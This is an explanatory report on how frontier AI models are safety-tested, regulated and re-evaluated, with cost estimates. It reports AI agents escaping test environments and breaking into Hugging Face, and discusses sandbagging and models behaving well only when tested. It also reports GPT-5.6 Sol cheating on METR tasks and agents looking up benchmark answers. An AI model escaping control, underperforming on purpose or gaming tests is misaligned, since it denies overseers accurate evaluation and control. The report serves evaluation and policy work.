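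In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. His description is fair as far as the timing of tests goes, because the law can hold a company only to a schedule that the company has already adopted.

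Whether breaking a commitment violates SB 53 may also depend on which document contains it. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the law, although it says the two together describe its practices. Breaking a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, or in a blog post such as the one on stage reviews, might not count as a breach of the named framework. The state could still argue that OpenAI had misled people about its safety practices, which is close to the argument it is now making in court.

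### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* report the same two claims.

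SB 53 is still relevant because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use it to pursue breaches of other laws. But the two claims as filed do not depend on a missed test or a late report.

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

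OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

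The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It would take 400 such violations to match the maximum penalty for a single one under SB 53:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400

Court orders could matter more than fines because a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models. Neither SB 53 nor a fine would do that directly.

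The state also complains that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with and training them. Testers need to remove safeguards for good elicitation, but each test without them risks an escape. A law that required more tests without requiring secure places to run them could therefore increase the danger the tests are meant to measure.

### New York and the federal accord

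New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and review it every year, but they decide when to test capabilities again. They must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

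California requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates some pressure to hire them. Neither sets a legal deadline for an audit. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

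### Two more months of reinforcement learning

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code releases a model on 1 February 2027, with a full assessment and all its reports in order. It trains the model further from 1 April to 31 May. Its staff start using the new version on 1 June, and customers in Europe and the United States get it on 15 June.

In Europe, the updated model still counts as the same model, because the Commission's guidelines, as METR quotes them, treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as part of a single life cycle. The developer therefore can't wait for its next "new" model to assess the update. It must run light tests at the trigger points set in its framework. METR's template puts one trigger point at the end of post-training, on 31 May, and another before new teams get access. With triggers like OpenAI's, the first tests might not come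 until the updated release on 15 June.

The developer's duties depend on how much the model has improved. If it solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks in February and now solves 55, the developer will struggle to call the change immaterial. In Europe the developer must then complete a new full assessment and an updated report by 15 June. In California it must publish a transparency report by the same day if the change counts as a substantial modification under the developer's own framework. New York's law would work similarly.

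If the model now solves 33 tasks, the developer may reasonably decide that its reasoning from February still holds. It can then release the update in Europe without a new full assessment, but the six-month report is still due by 1 August. The first exception doesn't apply, because the model's capabilities have changed slightly. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer could skip that report because the capabilities haven't changed *materially*. California would require nothing at release.

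| Date | Europe, under the Code | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April to 31 May: training | Light tests at the developer's own trigger points | Only the tests that the developer's framework promises |
| 1 June: internal use begins | A light test, if wider access is one of the triggers | The review described in the framework, if the use is extensive |
| 15 June: customers get the update | Full assessment and updated report completed, if the change undermines the old reasoning | Transparency report published, if the modification is substantial |
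| 1 August: six months after the first report | Updated report, unless one was completed in June or an exception applies | No new duty |

The two laws differ most if the developer keeps the improved version for its own staff. In Europe, the 15 June deadline no longer applies, because it covers only changes that reach the market. The light tests continue, and a large gain may still require an updated report within a reasonable time. In California, the developer must include any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the new version internally in its next quarterly summary. If it files at the end of each calendar quarter, that summary is due on 30 June, a month after staff began using the model.

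## How much a model can change between two tests

Further training and better elicitation can both make a test result out of date, but a retesting trigger based on training compute can account only for further training. Public measurements of how much further training changes a model are rare because few people outside AI developers get to test two checkpoints of the same model.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

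The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models. In spring 2026, it tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model made ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens in each (a token is a word or part of a word). The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

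The first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that capability can jump without the release of a new model.

The success rate had doubled, but with ten runs each this could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test measures how easily. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good, so that the 9 successes fell at random among the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to pick 9 runs out of 20, and in 31,060 of them the newer checkpoint gets six or more:

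31,060 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.18

A gap at least this wide in favour of the older checkpoint is just as likely, so two identical models would produce a gap of this size or larger, in one direction or the other, 37% of the time.

Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. AISI would have needed more than 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

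Other results make a real improvement more likely. AISI's second exercise, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The older checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older checkpoint also made ten attempts, an exact test on both exercises together gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

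In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI uses its index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to estimate that the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the industry's trend. The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead, so the two versions differ by roughly four months of ordinary progress. This estimate is imprecise, because the 90% intervals for the stronger version (3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 (1 to 5 months) overlap. It also isn't fully independent of AISI's result, since the index includes AISI's exercises.

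AISI does not report how much training separated the two checkpoints. A fourfold rise in compute seems unlikely so late in a model's development, so Anthropic's old trigger would probably not have required a new test.

### The tested checkpoint and the released one

The rise from 3 to 6 compares two different checkpoints, so it shouldn't be read as one month's growth. AISI's first results came from an earlier, internal checkpoint. According to Epoch AI, the stronger checkpoint is the one that Anthropic gave to a group of selected organisations on 7 April. Those organisations had been using it for weeks by the time AISI reported on it in May.

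Anyone relying on the first results would have believed that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but the version in use could. Epoch AI also traces part of a public argument to this confusion between versions. Some commentators concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which was true of the early version of Mythos Preview.

The problem is older than Mythos: in December 2024, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests for o1 on a near-final checkpoint and released a later one. Such mismatches are hard to avoid if testers need weeks and the developer keeps training in the meantime. A developer can at least run a light test on the final version and compare it with the fully tested checkpoint, much as Google DeepMind now does for later versions of a model. Developers can also publish which checkpoint each result belongs to, which takes almost no effort.

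### Measuring elicitation gains in units of compute

Training compute doesn't reflect gains made without changing a model's weights. To measure these gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the *compute-equivalent gain* in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique.

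To calculate it, researchers first measure a model trained with an amount of compute C. They then add the technique, for example a web browser or a better prompt, and measure the model again. Finally, they estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One example comes from mathematics. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) generated 100 answers to each problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.05% of the original training compute, so a developer that counts only raw training compute would record an increase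 of just that amount.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed more than a dozen techniques of this kind, including tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but several techniques made the model much more expensive to run. For example, choosing among 100 answers multiplied the running cost by about 200.

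These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other people's papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks on which their technique did well. Some of the large models in the comparisons were also poorly trained for their size, which inflates the estimated gain. If extra training compute barely helps on a benchmark, almost any technique appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. One estimate for a mathematics benchmark was a 1.2-million-fold increase, which they considered implausible. They also doubt that the gains multiply when a developer combines several techniques.

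Even so, a gain of 5 is larger than the fourfold rise in effective compute that previously required Anthropic to test again, and much larger than the factor of 1.5 that Anthropic's 2023 buffer left in the worst case. This comparison makes the buffer look slightly less adequate than it was, because competent testers already use well-known techniques, so only new ones should produce unexpected gains. But testers do miss well-known techniques, as Anthropic did when it left chain-of-thought prompting out of some tests before its 2024 review. That technique had an estimated gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, although Davidson and colleagues think the figure is too high.

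New techniques can also improve on old ones. In a later version of the mathematics method, people checked every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which brought a further gain of about 8 over the earlier way of training the checker.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

A more recent example shows how much a score can change while the model's weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

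In the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other set-up used OpenAI's own context management, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When a game grew too long, it also replaced the older parts with a summary (*compaction*).

The two best scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The fair comparison is along the rows:

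| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With OpenAI's context management, the better set-up, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens in the games it solved both ways.

OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in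 a higher score, but ARC Prize itself ran the later tests of Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and they don't involve anything like building a weapon or breaking into a network. The 36-point gap shows that a test set-up can hide most of what a model can do, but it doesn't mean that a hacking score would also rise by 36 points. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so outsiders didn't have to discover them later.

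The Astra scores also show how a repeat test can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Of the apparent 92-point rise, 55 points came from the new model and 37 from the different set-up and effort setting. A developer that improves its tests between rounds will likewise mix up changes in the model with changes in the test, unless it also runs the new model in the old set-up.

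### Gains on tests of dangerous abilities

For hacking, the best evidence comes from giving models more tokens to work with. AISI and the testing company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, most models stopped improving long before that point, so a small budget had little effect on their results. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed.

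AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, for the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, and those are likely to matter most for a capability threshold. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

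Extra tokens can be converted, very roughly, into training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that a tenfold saving in training compute costs 10^1.4, or about 25 times, as much compute when the model runs. At the same rate of exchange, a fourfold rise in training compute is worth

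4^1.4 ≈ 7

times as much compute per task. A user who spends seven times what the testers spent could therefore match the rise that once triggered a new test at Anthropic. The rate varies by task, and at some point extra tokens stop helping.

The token budget at which models stop improving depends heavily on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven benchmarks with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. On AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 percentage points. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

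One reason may be that the models in the hacking tests learned whether an answer was right and could try again if it wasn't. Real attackers often get this feedback too, because they can see whether they have got in, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks to find out whether a step has worked. None of the seven benchmarks tests the ability to build biological weapons, so a developer can't assume the hacking figures apply to that threshold.

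McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, mostly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A margin wide enough for last year's model may therefore be too narrow for this year's, even if attackers spend no more.

Attackers can change more than the budget. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took an openly available programming model and let it improve itself without outside help. They tried five methods:

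- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure
- training the model on its own successful solutions
- having the model redesign its scaffolding

Eight hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip raised a model's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to the baseline. A 40% rise would take a model from solving 20 of the 36 test puzzles to solving 28. The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students and the model was small, so the figure doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain. Some of the methods also need repeated attempts on a target that the attacker can reset, which a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords doesn't allow.

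Still, the experiment showed a gap in developers' testing at the time. Wei and colleagues point out that OpenAI's tests of o3 and Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounted for repeated attempts but used none of the last three methods. Those are the methods that outsiders are most likely to keep improving after a model's release.

### Testing for gains that have not happened yet

Developers try to anticipate later capability gains in three main ways. The most basic is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, known as a *helpful-only* model. This doesn't account for gains from tools or scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

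Before releasing a model, a developer can also fine-tune it as an attacker might. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, trying to make them as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report training the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. The resulting versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas.

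OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests of the larger model and agreed that it did not reach High. Few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's, so the tests are strong evidence about what attackers could have done with the model in August 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2027, when attackers may have better methods and the same weights will still be available.

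The third way is to add a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest, for example, that testers could count a task as passed at a lower success rate, as Anthropic did in 2023. They also think a developer can use a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use the model and can block risky enhancements. Such monitoring and blocking work when customers use the model through the company's own interface, but not when the weights have been published or stolen.

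The hard part is deciding how large the margin should be. For gains from extra tokens, McFadyen and colleagues offer a useful measure, the rate at which the score is still rising when the test stops. Suppose a model solves 57% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million. Doubling the budget adds 3 points, and since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the rate is

(60 − 57) ÷ 0.3 = 10 points per tenfold increase

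If the price of tokens falls tenfold before the next test, an attacker with the same budget could solve about 70% of the tasks. The developer would need a margin of at least 10 points to cover this source of improvement alone. A rate below 1 point suggests that more tokens would add little. The forecast is rough because the rate may change beyond the tested range. AISI is still working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

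No such curve exists for new inventions. Before someone thought of keeping the reasoning between moves, no one could have predicted from GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% that the score could triple. For gains like that, a developer can only look at how large past unexpected gains have been, or test again.

### When a low score may be deliberate

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*, is a particular problem for repeat tests. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks in January. By July, further training has raised the number it can solve to 50, but it deliberately fails 20 of those. The testers see 30 again and conclude that nothing has changed. Testing more often would not correct this mistake.

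A helpful-only version doesn't solve this, because a model that no longer refuses requests may still hide some of its ability. Fine-tuning before the test is more promising, because training that rewards correct solutions should push the model towards showing what it can do. But this works only if the testers can recognise a correct solution and the model produces one at least occasionally.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, for instance because the test network has no defenders, unlike a real company's. This doesn't necessarily invalidate a test of ability, because a model that knows it is being tested may still do its best. It is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model stays within its authorised limits, where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every round and still misbehave in use.

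A model is more likely to recognize tasks that testers have used before, because descriptions of them can end up in its training data. New tasks avoid this, but testers can't compare the scores directly with earlier ones. A mixture of old and new tasks is a reasonable compromise. Testers can also test several checkpoints from the same training run. If the hacking score stalls or falls between checkpoints while general programming ability keeps rising, they have reason to investigate before accepting the low score.

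## What a full battery costs in money and time

Larger token budgets, repeated runs and fresh tasks make a test more reliable but also more expensive. No major developer appears to publish the price of a full battery, but there is slightly more evidence about how long one takes. Anthropic's old policy allowed about a month, and OpenAI needed 25 days for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity rating alone.

Outsiders can only estimate the price of a full battery part by part. Most published figures come from benchmarks of ordinary skills, such as programming and mathematics, so they are only a rough guide to what safety tests cost. A test for dangerous capabilities may also need a sealed network, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or experts to mark the answers.

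### Automated question sets

Automatically graded question sets are the cheapest part of the battery. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines token prices with records of benchmark runs. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it gives a median cost of 8 cents among models that at some point offered the best value for money.

Models that reason at great length can cost far more to test. Gundlach and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI at its high setting. The bigger problem with most question sets, though, is that strong models already pass them.

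### Long agent tasks

An agent works through a task in many steps and rereads much of its earlier work along the way, which uses far more tokens than answering a question. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or on average

$40,000 ÷ 21,730 ≈ $1.84 per run

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks. Running a frontier model on just one benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829 before discounts for repeated text, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The same article cites a comparison in which one agent set-up cost up to 33 times as much as another on identical tasks.

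Staff time used to be a large part of the cost. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks. Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that runs the tasks on hundreds of machines at once, which cut the running time from weeks to hours.

The length of the tasks in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) makes them a better guide to the hardest safety tests. The benchmark consists of 68 unsolved mathematical problems. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, so a complete run can cost at most

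68 × $300 = $20,400

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within these limits. Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and the total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The three additional solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the $300 limit. A safety test with a similar limit could miss a dangerous ability that costs an attacker only a few hundred dollars more to use.

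AISI's simulated network attack, which allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, gives a rough price for an actual safety test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, ten full-length attempts would cost between $5,000 and $30,000 before discounts for repeated input. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% takes 40 or more attempts, which would cost at least $20,000 to $120,000 per checkpoint.

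Time limits also affect scores. On ExploitGym, a test in which models turn real software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 24.9% of cases within two hours and 33.7% within six.

These costs are also rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on a benchmark becomes 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. At that rate, a $20,000 set of agent tasks would cost between $60,000 and $360,000 a year later. The range is wide partly because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record during the study period, April 2024 to November 2025.

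Over the same period, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A developer can therefore cheaply check whether a small new model matches last year's best, but measuring what its own best model can do costs more each year.

### Expert red-teaming

Developers don't appear to publish the hours or fees of their expert red-teamers. OpenAI does give a figure for automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Before it released GPT-5.6 generally in July 2026, it spent about 700,000 GPU hours on this, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that comes to

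700,000 × $1.50 = $1.05 million

The work would take 70 hours with 10,000 such chips. This work tests the safeguards, so its cost is in addition to the cost of testing capabilities. OpenAI also had outside experts test both safeguards and capabilities, but doesn't say how many people took part or for how long.

### A human trial that outlasted its models

The slowest part is the human uplift trial. In the largest public example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models help novices with laboratory work similar to building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The novices worked with harmless materials in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions between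 26 June and 22 August 2025.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may still have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

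They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Suppose a future trial aims for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group, where 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test and 0.842 to the 80% chance:

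(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 250

That is more than three times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, and more laboratory space than most developers could easily find.

The models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. By the time the results came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, Anthropic already had Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic partly blamed the same kind of delay for its own inconclusive evidence on biology.

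This delay undermines a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If a trial finds that a model helps novices substantially, later models from the same developer probably will too, so the finding remains useful. A finding of little or no help applies only to the models tested.

No developer appears to publish the cost of a trial like this. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so their time alone came to

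153 × 37 × 4 = 22,644 hours

At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would be about $566,000, before laboratory space, materials and staff.

### Outside testing

METR, an outside evaluator, received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025, according to its report on the model. The best recent figure for staff time comes from Apollo Research's embedded assessment at OpenAI, which will take six people four months, or 24 person-months, but the assessment is much broader than one round of capability tests.

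Cost figures are harder to find. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR what its benchmark runs cost, he learned that the figures were not easy to produce.

Part of the work is interpreting the results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. To settle the question, it needed tasks that the model couldn't exploit, or people to examine what the model had done, rather than more computing time. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's account before publication.

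### Reports of shorter testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the same report, adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change reckless.

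OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, The Decoder reports. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of final models. OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical.

Automation plausibly explains part of the change. Kapoor and colleagues built software that can cut agent tests from weeks to hours without dropping any tasks. But automation can't make cells grow faster or increase the hours an expert can work in a day. A week is enough for the automated tests and a short round of red-teaming, while a new laboratory trial would have to start months earlier. In its reply, OpenAI doesn't explain how it handled those slower parts.

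In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Testers also told Axios that security benchmarks were becoming too expensive to build as they used more computing power. That month, OpenAI described the testing of GPT-5.6 as its most extensive yet.

Both accounts can be true, because a company can spend more computing time on tests while giving outsiders fewer days. The evidence for shorter testing comes mostly from unnamed testers. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, which shows that access varies between models and organisations. If developers published start and end dates for each part of the battery, outsiders could check the claims.

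### A budget for one year

These figures give a rough budget, with some assumptions. The hourly rates and team sizes below are invented, but the $20,000 for each set of agent tasks comes from Epoch AI's benchmark.

| Part of the battery | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | 10 sets at $100 | $1,000 |
| Agent tasks | 5 sets at $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 experts for four weeks, 1,600 hours at $150 | $240,000 |
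| Outside testing | 4 people for a month at $20,000 each | $80,000 |
| Human trial | 22,644 participant hours at $25, doubled to cover laboratory and staff | $1,132,200 |
| **Total** | | **$1,553,200** |

The human trial accounts for almost three-quarters of the total. Without it, a battery costs $421,000.

Suppose the developer releases six models or updates a year and saves 24 checkpoints worth testing. Its light test costs $21,000 and consists of the question sets and one set of agent tasks. Five times a year, the light test indicates a change that calls for a full battery, though some of these are false alarms.

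| Schedule | Full batteries | Light tests | Cost with a new human trial each time | Cost with one human trial a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every release | 6 | 0 | $9.3 million | $3.7 million |
| Every quarter | 4 | 0 | $6.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Every checkpoint | 24 | 0 | $37.3 million | $11.2 million |
| Light test at every checkpoint, full battery after an alarm | 5 | 24 | $8.3 million | $3.7 million |

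With one human trial a year, the light-test schedule costs about as much as testing every release, but the developer checks the model 24 times instead of six. The schedule costs $7.5 million less than running a full battery at every checkpoint. That saving would disappear if the number of alarms rose from five to 23.

Time is a tighter limit than money. If a full battery without the human trial takes a month, testing all 24 checkpoints in a year would take two teams working continuously. A new eight-week trial for each checkpoint would occupy almost four laboratories all year. One laboratory could run quarterly trials, but only if its staff could recruit participants and analyse the results in the five weeks between trials.

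The agent tasks will probably take up more of the budget each year. If their cost rises 3 to 18 times, as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate implies, next year's battery will cost about $620,000 to $2.1 million without the human trial. A company that can use 700,000 GPU hours for automated red-teaming could still afford that, but an independent tester might not be able to.

### What testers can reuse or automate

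The software for running agent tasks is the easiest part to reuse. The tasks become less useful over time because solutions get into training data. When Epoch AI chose its 68 problems in August 2026, nobody had solved any of them. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) listed solutions to 17, including some from outside its own tests.

Testers can also shorten the automated parts of the battery. According to daily.dev's summary of the Hugging Face article, ordinary question sets can be made 100 to 200 times smaller and still rank models in the same order, but agent benchmarks can be made only 2 to 3.5 times smaller. Preserving the ranking does little to ensure safety, because the few hardest tasks may barely affect it yet be the ones that reveal a dangerous ability.

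*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes saving money within each task by predicting early whether an agent will succeed and then stopping the run. On three agent benchmarks, this used fewer steps and tokens with little effect on the scores. The method is riskier for safety tests. GPT-6 Astra worked for 15 and 16 hours on the two problems it solved in Epoch AI's official run, and a predictor trained on weaker models might have stopped it much earlier.

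Capping spending on each task seems safer if testers only want to detect a change. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed METR's data and found that the length of the tasks models can complete still doubles about every three months when spending is capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost. A cheap test can therefore follow the trend in software tasks, though it would still understate what a model can do, especially in hacking.

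Even part of a human trial can be reused. The results of the internet-only group don't depend on which model is being tested, so a later trial could compare new participants with the earlier group. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', that would cut the number of participants from 153 to 77. But participants would no longer be randomly assigned between the two groups, so a difference in results might arise because the new participants were more skilled or the internet was more helpful than in 2025. A developer could use this comparison as an early warning and run a complete trial if the result looked worrying.

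Expert red-teaming is the hardest part to replace, because experts think of things that the automated tests leave out. Models can help by reading logs. Kapoor and colleagues used them to search the records of agent runs and found agents looking up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They also found a serious bug in one agent set-up, but only after they had paid for its runs.

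### What a missed change costs

The savings from light tests depend on how rarely they miss a dangerous change. Suppose a model changes dangerously three times a year and the light test misses one change in ten. It then misses 0.3 changes a year, or about one every three years. The light-test schedule saves $7.5 million a year compared with a full battery at every checkpoint, so for each missed change it saves

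$7.5 million ÷ 0.3 = $25 million

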